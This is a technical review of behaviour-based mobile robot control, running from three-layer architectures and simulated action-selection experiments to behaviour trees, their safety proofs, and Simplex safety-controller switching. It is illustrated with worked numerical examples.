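*Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots* reports significant improvements in how a real wheeled robot got around obstacles towards a goal after its designers combined commands with fuzzy logic, which similarly works with degrees of preference. The result supports Rosenblatt and Payton on steering, where intermediate commands usually make sense. It is less informative about choices such as whether to pick up a can, which have no useful midpoint.

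### Tooth and Rocky III

A small robot called Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, kept Brooks's layers but changed how they interacted. It was 30 centimetres long and ran on two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up in a gripper and returned them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, an outdoor robot called Rocky III did a similar job with the same control method.

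In Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers normally gave input or advice to lower ones instead of replacing their results, so the lower layers' own abilities stayed in use. Allen had one such connection, the wire that fed Pathplan's heading into Avoid.

Gat reports that both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing. If that means 60 trials, a robot that failed 5 per cent of the time would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all, so this is good evidence that the robots were reliable at their own task.

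The comparison between Tooth and Herbert is weaker evidence about architecture. Gat helped build the alternative to subsumption, so he was not a neutral judge, although he acknowledges that Herbert was a much more ambitious robot. Herbert located its cans with a vision system, whereas Tooth had simple sensors and a light to guide it home. Nobody ran either robot's controller on the other's task.

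Engineers also had to rewrite the control program of Tooth or Rocky III to give the robot a new task, which Gat calls a serious drawback. Each robot's layers could exchange advice about how to fetch a cup, but no part of the robot could switch it to a different task.

### Dividing a controller by what it stores

At least three groups solved this problem in much the same way at about the same time. Each used a third component, a sequencer, to connect fast reactive control to a slow planner. One of the three designers, Connell, had built Herbert and based his sequencer on subsumption. James Firby first described a three-layer architecture in his 1989 thesis. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefly ran his version on a robot named Robbie but left no record of the results.

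Gat attributes the agreement between the groups to the problems that stored information causes. A plan contains predictions, and a sense-plan-act robot goes wrong when they no longer match the world. Brooks avoided this by storing as little as possible, but that makes a robot depend on its current sensor readings. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, making the wall seem to vanish. The robot may then hit the wall unless it remembers detecting it a second ago and slows down.

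The three-layer design keeps each kind of stored information in the component that can handle it. The two best-known versions, 3T and Gat's ATLANTIS, use different names for the parts:

| Name in ATLANTIS | Name in 3T | What it stores | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Skill layer | As little as possible | Links sensors to motors in fast feedback loops |
| Sequencer | Sequencing layer | Memories of the past | Selects behaviours and responds to their results |
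| Deliberator | Planning layer | Predictions of the future | Runs slow computations such as planning |

The controller holds a library of behaviours such as following a wall. Each must finish a cycle of computation within a short, fixed time to keep the robot stable. A behaviour may keep a little information, for instance to smooth out noisy readings, but any other memory must expire after a set period so that errors in it don't last longer than that. Brooks's time limits on suppression similarly limited how long a wrong command could last.

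The sequencer cannot rely on a fixed list of steps, because a behaviour may not have the intended result. Its program therefore includes responses to failures and can manage several tasks in parallel. It may store as much as it needs to, but it must not run any computation that is slow compared with changes in the robot's surroundings, which in practice rules out searching through possible futures.

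Such searches belong in the deliberator, which runs as a separate process. The robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator returns an answer. "Slow" here is relative to the environment. Gat points out that if the world changed slowly enough, or planners were fast enough, a planner could run inside the controller, which would make the architecture sense-plan-act again. The boundaries between the layers came from experience with robots of the time, not from theory.

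### A door that will not open

Gat's rule that behaviours should detect their own failures, or "fail cognizantly", can make a robot much more reliable even if the behaviours themselves get no better. Take the six-step task from before, with each step working nine times in ten. If the robot detects every failure and can try each step once more, with the same chance of success, a step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 94 per cent of the time, up from 53. Detection has to be good, however. If the robot notices only half of its failures, the figure is about 71 per cent:

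$$(0.9+0.1\times0.5\times0.9)^6=0.945^6\approx0.71.$$

Suppose a three-layer robot has to take a parcel to an office behind a closed door. The deliberator searches the map and chooses the route through this door, which is shorter than the route through a second door. The sequencer runs a behaviour that drives to the door while avoiding contact. At the door, the sequencer switches to a pushing behaviour, which permits contact, and sets a maximum force. The switch suspends contact avoidance for only as long as the task requires, which neither fixed order of priority could do.

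As the controller pushes, the motor current climbs to the limit, but the wheels do not turn for two seconds. The pushing behaviour therefore stops and reports failure, with no information about the cause.

The sequencer records the first failed push. Because the robot may have been badly aligned, the sequencer backs it away, lines it up and starts the push again. If that also fails, bad alignment no longer explains the result, and the sequencer's program treats the door as locked. The controller needs memory to do this because both pushes produce the same sensor readings.

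The robot now has to search for another route. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer sends the deliberator a query for a path that avoids this door. While the search runs, which takes ten seconds, the sequencer moves the robot out of the doorway, with obstacle avoidance back on in case somebody comes past. When the new path arrives, the sequencer starts the behaviours that drive the robot along it.

Without a check after each step, a sense-plan-act robot would continue its plan and try to drive through the closed door. Allen would have given up on the door after a few idle seconds, but might then have chosen it again.

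The three-layer robot can still wrongly register a behaviour as successful. If its wheels slip on a polished floor, they turn while the robot stays in place, and a behaviour that monitors only the wheels will report success. The sequencer then starts the next behaviour in front of a closed door, which is the sense-plan-act error on a smaller scale. An engineer can guard against this by adding a second sensor, such as a sonar whose reading must change when the door opens.

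### Whether the planner directs or answers

In 3T, the sequencing layer carries out the planning layer's plan, so control runs from the top down. The sequencer uses Firby's language, Reactive Action Packages (RAPs), which he designed so that an automatic planner could work with it. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the deliberator, although the deliberator looks furthest ahead and sits above it in the diagram. The sequencer decides when to request a computation, as it did at the locked door, and the deliberator runs it.

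The versions overlap in practice. RAPs can call on specialised planners while the robot runs, and an ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and then follow it. Engineers used the sequencer's language this way on an autonomous spacecraft. Both versions are hierarchical with respect to the controller, whose behaviours run only when the sequencer selects them, but designers choose separately how to rank the upper two layers.

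That choice influenced the sequencer's programming language, and therefore how much an engineer can check in advance. RAPs is a restricted language that treats all outcomes of an action alike. ATLANTIS later used ESL, which Gat built on top of the general-purpose language Lisp. ESL treats one outcome as normal and the others as failures. Gat found it more convenient and easier to extend than RAPs, but harder to analyse.

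### Alfred at the 1993 robot contest

Gat describes one three-layer robot, Alfred, in detail. It was a cylinder twelve inches across with a ring of twelve sonars, and it competed in two events at a 1993 contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

A safety routine ran continuously in the controller. It stopped the robot if an obstacle was very near and slowed it if one was further off. When the way was clear, it let the robot speed up only gradually, so a single false "clear" reading from the sonar had little effect. The controller steered away from obstacles to one side, but it had no basis for choosing left or right when an obstacle was straight ahead, so the sequencer made that choice.

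In the first event, robots had to escape from a furnished office by whichever of three doors the organisers had opened, then cross an area full of boxes. Alfred wandered for a minute to determine its position, then drove from the middle of the room towards one of the doors. If it had not got out within a time limit, the sequencer sent it to try the next door. Alfred came second without any planning, even though a time limit is about the crudest way to detect a failure.

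In the second event, the robot had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a complete map but not its starting position. It drove to the nearest object and followed it for two metres to check that it was a wall. The wall-following behaviour stopped if it went two metres without a valid sonar reading. As Alfred followed the wall, the sequencer recorded each turn and the deliberator compared the sequence with the map. Once the sequence fitted only one place, Alfred had its position and could plan its search. It was the only robot to complete the event. However, it had no sensor that could recognise a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when one was near.

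The deliberator used exhaustive search, which was feasible because the maze was small. For Gat, the attraction of the design is that very simple planning was enough for a complex task because a sequencer managed the behaviours. He also admits that he broke his own rules by putting Alfred's response to collisions in the controller instead of the sequencer. The motors were already under strain by the time the robot detected a collision, and the controller could back it away sooner.

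By 1998 at least half a dozen robots had used some version of the three-layer architecture, and Gat called it the de facto standard. Its adoption by engineers is some evidence that the design works, and so is its success in a maze that no other entrant finished. But the entrants differed in their hardware and programmers as well as their architectures, and each event was closer to a single trial than to an experiment. Meanwhile, researchers who wanted to change only the method of choosing actions were turning to simulated animals.

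## 1989–2000: Flat and hierarchical action selection compared in simulation

With a simulated animal, a researcher can change the method of choosing actions while keeping the body, senses and world the same. Robot contests didn't allow this because entrants brought their own hardware. Toby Tyrrell built such an animal at the University of Edinburgh in the early 1990s. The methods he tested in it included a flat network that Pattie Maes had designed at MIT.

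### Maes's network

*How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) treats an agent as a collection of equally ranked behaviours, called "competence modules", such as drinking or approaching water. Which behaviour acts depends on activation, a number that each behaviour holds and passes on to others. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) sets out the rules of this mechanism step by step.

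The designer gives each behaviour three lists: the preconditions that must hold before it can run, the conditions it is likely to make true, and those it is likely to make false. The lists determine all the links. A behaviour that cannot run yet passes activation back to any behaviour that could supply a missing precondition. A behaviour that can run passes activation forward to those it would enable. Each behaviour also takes activation away from any that would destroy one of its preconditions. In each cycle, the activation $\alpha_i$ of behaviour $i$ becomes

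$$\alpha_i+\phi E_i+\gamma G_i-\delta H_i+\sum_{j\in B_i}\alpha_j+\frac{\phi}{\gamma}\sum_{j\in F_i}\alpha_j-\frac{\delta}{\gamma}\sum_{j\in C_i}\alpha_j .$$

Here $E_i$ is the number of the behaviour's preconditions that are true, $G_i$ is the total strength of the goals it would serve, and $H_i$ is the total strength of the goals it would undo. $B_i$ contains the behaviours with an unmet precondition that $i$ could make true, $F_i$ those that would enable $i$, and $C_i$ those that $i$ would disrupt. The designer sets $\phi$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ once for the whole network. Maes also divides each input by the number of behaviours that share it and by the length of the receiving behaviour's list.

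After each cycle, the network runs the most active behaviour whose preconditions hold and whose activation exceeds a threshold. If no behaviour qualifies, the threshold drops by 10 per cent and another cycle begins. Once a behaviour has run, its activation returns to zero.

Three behaviours are enough to show the effect. Explore has no preconditions and may bring water into view. Approach needs water in view and brings the animal to it. Drink needs water within reach and satisfies thirst. Thirst has a strength of 1, $\gamma=1$, $\phi=0.5$, and the threshold is 1. All activations start at zero, and outside inputs arrive before the behaviours share activation.

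Suppose the animal sees water a few steps away. Drink gets 1 from thirst, and Approach gets 0.5 from the sight of water. Drink cannot run, so it passes 1 back to Approach, which reaches 1.5. Approach passes 0.25 forward to Drink, which reaches 1.25. Approach then runs because only its precondition holds.

If no water is in view, Drink still passes 1 back to Approach, but Approach cannot run either, so the threshold falls to 0.9. In the second cycle, Approach passes its 1 to Explore, which can run, and the animal looks for water. The network thus selects the first step towards satisfying a need without a planner and without any behaviour commanding another.

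### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell's animal is a male that lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. It must manage 13 problems, including finding food and water, keeping clean, escaping predators, returning to its den by nightfall and mating, and it chooses among 35 actions. It sees at most three squares away, often wrongly, and at night it sees nothing outside its own square. It lives for up to ten days of 500 time steps each. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

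Besides Maes's network, Tyrrell tested two designs without a hierarchy. In the drives model, the animal takes whichever action best suits its strongest need. In a model by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, each need fills a reservoir that empties when the animal acts on that need.

Tyrrell also tested two kinds of hierarchy. In a strict hierarchy, the agent selects one need, then one of that need's sub-tasks, then one action, and the options it rejects have no influence. In a free-flow hierarchy, every need sends preferences down through its sub-tasks, and the agent selects only among the actions at the bottom. He adapted the free-flow design from Rosenblatt and Payton's robot controller, in which behaviours gave weights to all the possible commands.

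He ran each design for about 1,650 lives in each of four worlds. These were a standard world and three variants that changed how the animal perceived, navigated or moved. The average number of matings per life was:

| Design | Standard | Perception changed | Navigation changed | Movement changed | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
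| Strict hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Having a hierarchy doesn't explain this ranking. The strict hierarchy and the drives model scored about the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Their similarity isn't very surprising because Tyrrell calculated the strengths of the needs in the same way for both. The winning design is a hierarchy only in a weak sense. Its higher nodes send positive or negative preferences to lower nodes, which combine them with preferences from elsewhere. No single node can set a goal for another or overrule it.

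### Why Maes's network did badly

Maes's animal mated about once in every four lives. Tyrrell traced the main faults to one design decision, which was to have a need activate only the behaviour that satisfies it directly, such as drinking. Preparatory behaviours, such as approaching water, receive that activation only through the behaviour they prepare for.

The network does not record where activation came from, so no single rule for combining it suits every case. Three eating behaviours, for cereal, fruit and prey, all pass activation from hunger to "approach food". Because this activation all comes from one need, the network should divide the total by three. "Explore" receives activation from hunger, thirst and the urge to mate, which are separate needs, so there the network should add the activation without dividing. Tyrrell tried dividing and not dividing, and eventually used the average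 of the two.

The other fault is a feedback loop. Suppose the animal in the example still sees water a few steps away, but is also standing on food and is as hungry as it is thirsty. Eat gains 0.5 from the food and 1 from hunger in every cycle, so it reaches 1.5 and then 3. Approach also reaches 1.5 in the first cycle, but it and Drink keep activating each other, so it reaches 4.25 in the second. If the threshold is too high for either Eat or Approach to run after the first cycle, the animal leaves the food and walks towards the water. For a simple case of this kind, Tyrrell showed that the preparatory behaviour overtakes the other within five cycles whatever the settings.

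The network also had smaller problems. Its sensors registered whether water was present but not how much, and resetting a behaviour's activation to zero after it ran made the animal less likely to continue eating. Tyrrell repeated his case against the network in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994).

In the network's defence, Maes had specified it more precisely than others had specified their designs, which, as Tyrrell acknowledged, left less room to interpret it favourably. Both main faults arise when several needs compete, so a robot with one goal at a time would largely avoid them. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, which extends the network to harder planning tasks, describes the original as fast, robust and flexible in unpredictable surroundings. *Dynamic Selection of Evolved Neural Controllers for Higher Behaviors of Mobile Robot* uses it to combine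 simple controllers, such as going straight and avoiding obstacles, on a simulated robot.

In *Modelling Actions Selection and Learning in a Software Pet* (1992), Maes added learning so that a creature could change its choices with experience. Learning could in principle solve the division problem by giving each link its own weight, but the network would then have many more weights to get right.

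### Why the free-flow hierarchy did well

A free-flow hierarchy avoids the loss of information that Rosenblatt and Payton criticised in subsumption. For example, a hazard to the north only counts against going north, so the animal can still head west for food. Needs also activate preparatory behaviours directly, rather than through the indirect route that caused problems in Maes's network.

The first version nevertheless scored zero. So many needs sent preferences to the movement actions that the animal kept walking and hardly ever ate, drank or mated. Tyrrell therefore added penalties for options whose reward was distant or uncertain. He also replaced the simple sum of preferences with a compromise between the sum and the largest single preference.

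Without these repairs, Rosenblatt and Payton's design did worse than Maes's network, so its eventual success cannot come from free flow alone. Tyrrell tried to be fair by spending about the same time tuning each design and changing none of their central ideas. But Rosenblatt and Payton had left open the rule for combining preferences, so he could repair their design within those limits, while Maes's network would have needed a different way of passing activation.

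The comparison between the two hierarchies is more informative because, below the top level, the strict version had the same connections, weights and penalties but let only one preference through at each point. Its lower score, 6.11 against 8.31, is good evidence that discarding preferences worsens performance. In the world with changed perception, though, the scores were 3.48 and 3.61, a difference that chance could explain. Combining preferences may help little when the animal perceives its surroundings badly.

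### Bryson's structured plans

In 2000, Joanna Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* challenged the free-flow design in the same world, using Tyrrell's code for it. Her architecture, Edmund, has a short, prioritized list of drives, each with a trigger. At every time step, the program checks the list from the top and selects the first drive whose trigger fires. That drive has its own ranked list of steps, some of which are fixed sequences of actions. The rest of the plan does not affect behavior until the next check.

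Her plan gave fleeing from predators the highest priority, followed by mating, going home, looking around, and eating or drinking. Going home and looking around each had to wait at least five cycles before running again, so that they didn't block all the behaviors ranked below them.

Bryson's first version only tried to mate. It copulated with a mate it had already courted, courted any other mate in its square, and otherwise pursued one. It lived for less than half a day on average but scored slightly more than 2, about eight times as much as Maes's network. Because an animal that ignored food, water and predators could score nearly as well as Lorenz's model, the score was only a loose measure of competent control.

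She then added behaviours gradually, testing the changes over roughly 800 lives each, and watched the animal on screen to find its mistakes. It often froze in front of ground predators, for example, and they killed it. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best sets, which raised the score by another 25 per cent. She also ran both designs in versions of the worlds with much less food:

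| World | Edmund, normal food | Free-flow, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Free-flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception changed | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation changed | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement changed | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund won in three worlds out of four, but its overall lead was not statistically significant. With scarce food, its average fell by about 2 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the free-flow hierarchy. Bryson reports no retuning of either design for scarce food, so this is the better test of how they handle conditions they were not designed for. In the navigation world, Edmund even did better when food was scarce than when it was normal, perhaps because its plan made it spend too much time eating when food was normal.

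### Fewer conflicts for the designer to settle

Bryson's main argument is that hierarchy reduces the designer's work. If 24 behaviours are always active, the designer has to consider how each might interfere with all the others, which makes 276 pairs. If the designer sorts them into six groups of four and lets only one group act at a time, there are 15 pairs of groups and 36 pairs of behaviours within groups, or 51 in all. Putting the behaviours within each group in a fixed sequence also settles the 36 pairs within groups.

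Edmund had 26 thresholds, all but six of them set to one of four standard values, while the free-flow hierarchy had 264 weights. Tyrrell had tried to set the numbers in his mechanisms automatically with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best settings found so far. This failed, partly because the best value for one need depended on the values for all the others.

The effects of additions are also easier to predict in a ranked list. A new drive at the bottom cannot take control from any drive above it, whereas a new need in a free-flow hierarchy can change any choice whose options it weights differently.

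In Bryson's experiment, strict priorities matched the best free-flow score with about a tenth as many numbers to set. She concludes that an agent may do better by ignoring some of the information it has. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because she tuned one design against a known target, while Tyrrell had divided his time among several designs.

### Success and predictability

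Tyrrell compared his simulator to a canary in a coal mine, because a low score warns of a problem but doesn't prove there is one. He trusted a low score only when he could trace it to a fault that would also matter elsewhere, as he did with Maes's feedback loop. Small differences in score between designs are weaker evidence, since he tuned all the designs by hand and the simulated world left out almost all social life.

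The score also measures success, not predictability. Tyrrell's figures show that individual lives varied so much that, even with the best designs, nobody could have predicted how a particular animal would do. The standard deviation was about 80 per cent of the average for the free-flow hierarchy, about 100 per cent for the drives model and the strict hierarchy, and 200 per cent for Maes's network. Bryson's standard errors imply a spread for Edmund similar to the free-flow hierarchy's. But every life began in a new random world, so these figures mix luck with differences in control.

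### What different traditions converged on

Bryson also compared architectures from several research traditions in *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*. She found that hierarchical control was useful but not sufficient, and that its insufficiency had obscured its value. An agent in a changing environment also needs a parallel system that monitors its surroundings while it acts. Modularity seemed to benefit every architecture.

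Bryson lists several other systems that choose actions through a hierarchy but can interrupt it, including Gat's three-layer ATLANTIS and a design by Aaron Sloman in which "alarms" redirect attention. Edmund allows interruptions by rechecking its drives at every step, so the animal can abandon a mate as soon as it notices a predator.

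## Behaviour trees, safety overrides and what can be proved

Brooks relied on his layers interacting to produce the right behaviour, but he had no proof that they would. Computer-game programmers later developed the behaviour tree, a stricter way of combining behaviours, to build characters from parts they could test and reuse separately. Robot engineers then adopted it. Like Bryson's Edmund, a behaviour tree rechecks its options at every step. It combines them using a few exact rules, which are simple enough for researchers to prove theorems about.

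### Ticks and return values

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes a tree whose root sends a signal, called a tick, down the branches at a regular rate. A leaf runs only while it receives ticks. Some leaves are conditions, which check a fact such as whether a ball is close. Others are actions, such as approaching the ball. At each tick, a leaf returns Success, Failure or, if it is an action that has not finished, Running.

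The nodes between the root and the leaves direct the ticks. A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right until one returns Failure or Running, and then returns that value. It returns Success only if every child succeeds. A Fallback node also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops when one returns Success or Running and returns that value. It returns Failure only if every child fails. A Sequence suits steps that must all succeed, and a Fallback suits alternatives listed in order of preference.

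Suppose a robot is carrying a ball to a bin when somebody takes the ball and drops it on the floor. On the next tick, the condition "ball close" returns Failure, so the tick goes to the action that approaches the ball. The action that drives to the bin stops because it no longer receives ticks. According to *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), the Running value makes such interruptions possible because it lets the program evaluate the whole tree at every tick instead of waiting for an action to finish.

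The designer of a finite state machine, the usual alternative, has to specify each such jump separately. If any of ten behaviours may follow any other, that takes 90 transitions, and an eleventh behaviour adds 20 more. In a tree, each leaf returns its value to its parent, which determines what runs next, much as a function returns to the line that called it. Whoever writes a leaf doesn't need to know what runs before or after it. Subsumption's layers lacked such a fixed interface, which was Hartley and Pipitone's main complaint.

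Constant rechecking is a drawback when conditions take a lot of resources to test, and a robot on a fully predictable production line gains nothing from it. Colledanchise and Ögren report that a team from KTH, a university in Stockholm, used behaviour trees in the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, in which robots took products off a shelf. The trees helped the team combine code from programmers with different styles, and it did best of the four teams that used the same type of robot. The shared hardware makes this a fairer comparison than the 1993 robot contest, but the teams' software surely differed in much more than architecture.

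### Subsumption as a Fallback node

Colledanchise and Ögren show how to turn a subsumption design into a tree. Their example has three controllers in order of priority. One stops the robot if it overheats, one recharges it when necessary, and one does its other tasks. Each becomes an action that returns Running when it needs to act and Failure when it doesn't. The designer puts all three under one node:

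```
Fallback(Stop if overheated, Recharge if needed, Do other tasks)
```

Suppose the robot is not overheated but its battery is low. The tick first reaches "Stop if overheated", which returns Failure, and then "Recharge if needed", which sends the robot to its charger and returns Running. The Fallback stops there, so "Do other tasks" gets no tick.

On the way, the robot overheats. At the next tick, "Stop if overheated" returns Running and the tick goes no further, so the robot halts even though its battery is still low. Once the robot has cooled down, the action returns Failure again and the robot continues to the charger. The tree selects the same controller as the original design in all eight combinations of controllers that do and don't need to act.

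The equivalence covers only part of what Brooks built in 1986, because it defines subsumption as an order of priority among complete controllers. On Brooks's robot Allen, a wire could also end inside a lower layer and replace its goal, and each suppression lasted for a set time. A plain Fallback has neither feature, and it still loses information in an override, a fault that Rosenblatt and Payton found. However, it shows the whole order of priority in one place, and an engineer can replace any of the three actions with a larger tree.

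### What a tree without memory cannot do

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, proved that a pure behaviour tree, one that stores no variables, can produce any reactive behaviour and nothing else. The same holds for decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, and for teleo-reactive programs, which are ranked lists of condition-action rules. Finite state machines can produce all reactive behaviours and some non-reactive ones.

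A state machine can respond to the same input differently at different times. The three-layer robot had to do this at the locked door, where a pure behaviour tree would choose the same action after each failed push.

The difference disappears if the designer adds a variable that the tree can read and write. The designer numbers the machine's states and stores the current state's number in the variable. At each tick, the tree looks up the number, performs that state's action and writes the next number. But the result is hard to read, because the order of the branches no longer means anything and no branch makes sense alone. Biggar and colleagues suggest that where history matters, an explicit state machine may be clearer. For example, it could set the robot's mode, with a separate tree for each mode. The sequencer in three-layer robots did something similar.

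Some behaviour trees have Sequence nodes that remember which of their children have already succeeded. Colledanchise and Ögren regard these nodes as shorthand, since extra conditions can achieve the same effect. Biggar and colleagues proved that trees with such nodes can do more than pure trees but less than state machines. The two views are compatible because the extra conditions must depend on the past, which requires memory outside the tree.

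### Guarantees that survive combination

To prove that a combination of behaviours works, Colledanchise and Ögren start with what each behaviour achieves alone. They call a behaviour finite-time successful if, from every state in some region, it reaches Success within a fixed time without leaving the region first. Suppose a Fallback tries behaviour A and then behaviour B. If both are finite-time successful, A runs only in its own region, and B always ends in A's region, then the Fallback is finite-time successful from any state in either region, and its time limit is the sum of the two limits. This is because B brings the robot into A's region, where A, which has priority, takes over and finishes.

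Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a small humanoid robot that has to walk home. It can walk only when standing, stand up only from sitting, and sit up from lying down. At the speeds they give, walking takes at most 5 seconds, standing up 4 and sitting up 10, so the robot gets home within 19 seconds from any position. (The book gives 24 because it miscalculates the walking time, 0.5 divided by 0.1, as 10.) The theorem assumes every action always works as described. They concede this is a strong assumption, since a humanoid's grasp, for instance, is somewhat unreliable.

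Their safety theorem covers a Sequence made up of a guard followed by any other behaviour. From anywhere in a safe zone, the guard must be able to keep the robot out of the forbidden states and bring it to a state where the guard returns Success. The other behaviour runs only in those Success states. If the safe zone extends beyond them in every direction by more than the robot can travel in one time step, the robot cannot reach a forbidden state without first landing in the zone, where the guard takes over.

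For example, a guard may have to stop a robot from running out of power. The robot stays within 100 units of its charger and uses 0.1 per cent of its battery per unit on the way back, so the return trip uses at most 10 per cent. The guard takes over once the battery is down to 20 per cent. If the other behaviour uses less than 5 per cent in any one step, the guard starts with more than 15 per cent, and the robot reaches the charger with more than 5 per cent left. Within these limits, the guarantee holds however complicated or faulty the other behaviour is. If the robot could wander 200 units away, however, the return trip could use 20 per cent and the guarantee would fail.

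The guard must also keep the robot charging until the battery is full. Otherwise the robot would leave the charger at just over 20 per cent and turn back almost at once, a fault known as chattering. Since the tree has no memory, the guard keeps the robot charging whenever it is at the charger and its battery isn't full. A robot that is only passing the charger with its battery at 60 per cent will therefore stop to charge too.

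### Adding a subtree

An engineer now wants this robot to follow visitors around the building. If "Follow visitor" goes inside the robot's other tasks, the battery guarantee still holds, provided that the new behaviour respects the limits on distance and power. But suppose the engineer doesn't want the robot to abandon a visitor, and gives the new behaviour the highest priority:

```
Fallback(Follow visitor, Sequence(Guard battery, Do other tasks))
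```

While a visitor is present, "Follow visitor" returns Running and the guard gets no ticks, so a long tour will empty the battery even though nobody has changed the guard. Brooks's rule of leaving finished layers alone has the same weakness.

Biggar and colleagues' theorem on changes to modules distinguishes the two cases. A module has a fixed interface, with one entry point and one destination for each return value that leads out of it. In a behaviour tree, the modules are exactly the subtrees. Collapsing a module into a single action with the same return values leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, so any test for whether one action can safely replace another also works for whole modules.

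One such test requires the new module to return the same values as the old one in the same situations, and to guarantee at least as much about what happens in the world. If the module passes, everything that engineers had proved about the whole tree remains true. If "Follow visitor" goes inside the robot's other tasks, the engineers can apply this test to those tasks. If it goes at the top instead, the smallest module that contains the change is the entire tree, so they have to verify everything again.

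Even the order of two checks can make a controller unsafe. Biggar and colleagues designed a controller for a solar-powered drone that had to photograph a target, be on the ground if its battery ran out, and be either on the ground or at high altitude during a storm. Their first design checked the weather before the battery. It looked right, but verification software found a case in which the drone climbed to avoid rising wind while its battery was low, and the battery ran out in the air.

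Checking the battery first fixed this fault but exposed another. A drone with a low battery now landed and never took off again, so it was safe but took no photograph. The design met all the requirements only after the researchers added an action that made the drone climb again. The proof guarantees a photograph only if the weather eventually stays calm and bright.

### When the simple controller takes over

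The battery guard is the simplest part of its tree, yet it overrides everything else. Hartley and Pipitone had wanted low levels to be able to override higher ones in this way. Control engineers have a general design for this, called Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years earlier.

Simplex has three parts: a complex controller, a safety controller and a decision module that switches between them. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and nobody has to verify it. It may be a neural network or even a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. In one system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and then pulls up.

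The hard part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe for ever. A car travelling at high speed one metre from a wall is not in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit the wall yet. The decision module must therefore switch while the machine can still recover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on.

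Suppose a robot is driving at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$. The complex controller can accelerate it by at most $a$, the safety controller brakes at a rate $b$, and the decision module checks every $T$ seconds. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for one interval and then brakes to a stop. The complex controller may stay in charge only if

$$d>vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

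For example, a robot might be moving at 2 metres per second, able to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2, with a check every 0.1 seconds. It could stop within 1 metre if it braked at once, but the condition requires 1.31 metres. If the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, the complex controller keeps control. If the robot then accelerates, it is 1.295 metres from the wall at the next check and moving at 2.1 metres per second. The condition now requires 1.425 metres, so the safety controller takes over, and the robot can stop 19 centimetres from the wall.

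If the decision module checked only every half second, the robot would need 2.69 metres at the original speed, so slow checking makes the design much more cautious. A wrong model is a more serious problem. If a wet floor halved its braking, the robot would hit the wall at about 1.35 metres per second. The guarantee also fails if the safety controller or the decision module malfunctions, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses.

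Moving obstacles require further assumptions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that other vehicles will keep their speed and direction for a short time, so its predictions may be wrong if one swerves.

The decision module also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back when the system is safe and stable. If the robot in the example used the same condition for switching in both directions, it would return control to the complex controller after half a second of braking, while still moving at 1.1 metres per second. A faulty complex controller might then accelerate again, and the robot would alternately speed up and brake as it approached the wall. It would not hit the wall, but a stricter condition for switching back would make its motion smoother.

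Recent work tries to make Simplex less cautious without making it too slow. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares two approaches. Engineers can calculate the switching condition in advance, which makes each check quick but may rule out many safe states, or the machine can look for a proof of safety as it runs, which takes more computing. In some versions of the second approach, the machine falls back on a stored safe plan if the proof takes too long.

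Simplex answers Hartley and Pipitone's objection because its safety controller takes over only when necessary. A robot can approach a wall if it moves slowly. To push a door or dock with its charger, it needs a definition of safety that permits gentle contact, which the designer has to supply. Enforced limits on language-model agents apply the same principle by letting ordinary software override a far more capable model.

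### Splitting one problem into slow and fast layers

In Simplex, the checked controller replaces the unchecked one. A planner and a tracking controller instead work together all the time, so the designer must decide what the planner may send to the controller. Matni and colleagues derive this by writing the whole task as a single problem and then splitting it.

In an example from Matni and colleagues, a wheeled robot must visit a small circle in the centre of a square and then go to the upper right corner. The problem is to find steering commands that do this without leaving the square. They add two descriptions of the robot's movement: a list of grid cells to visit and a planned path through them. If the cells, the path and the robot's real movement must all agree exactly, the problem is the same as before and just as hard.

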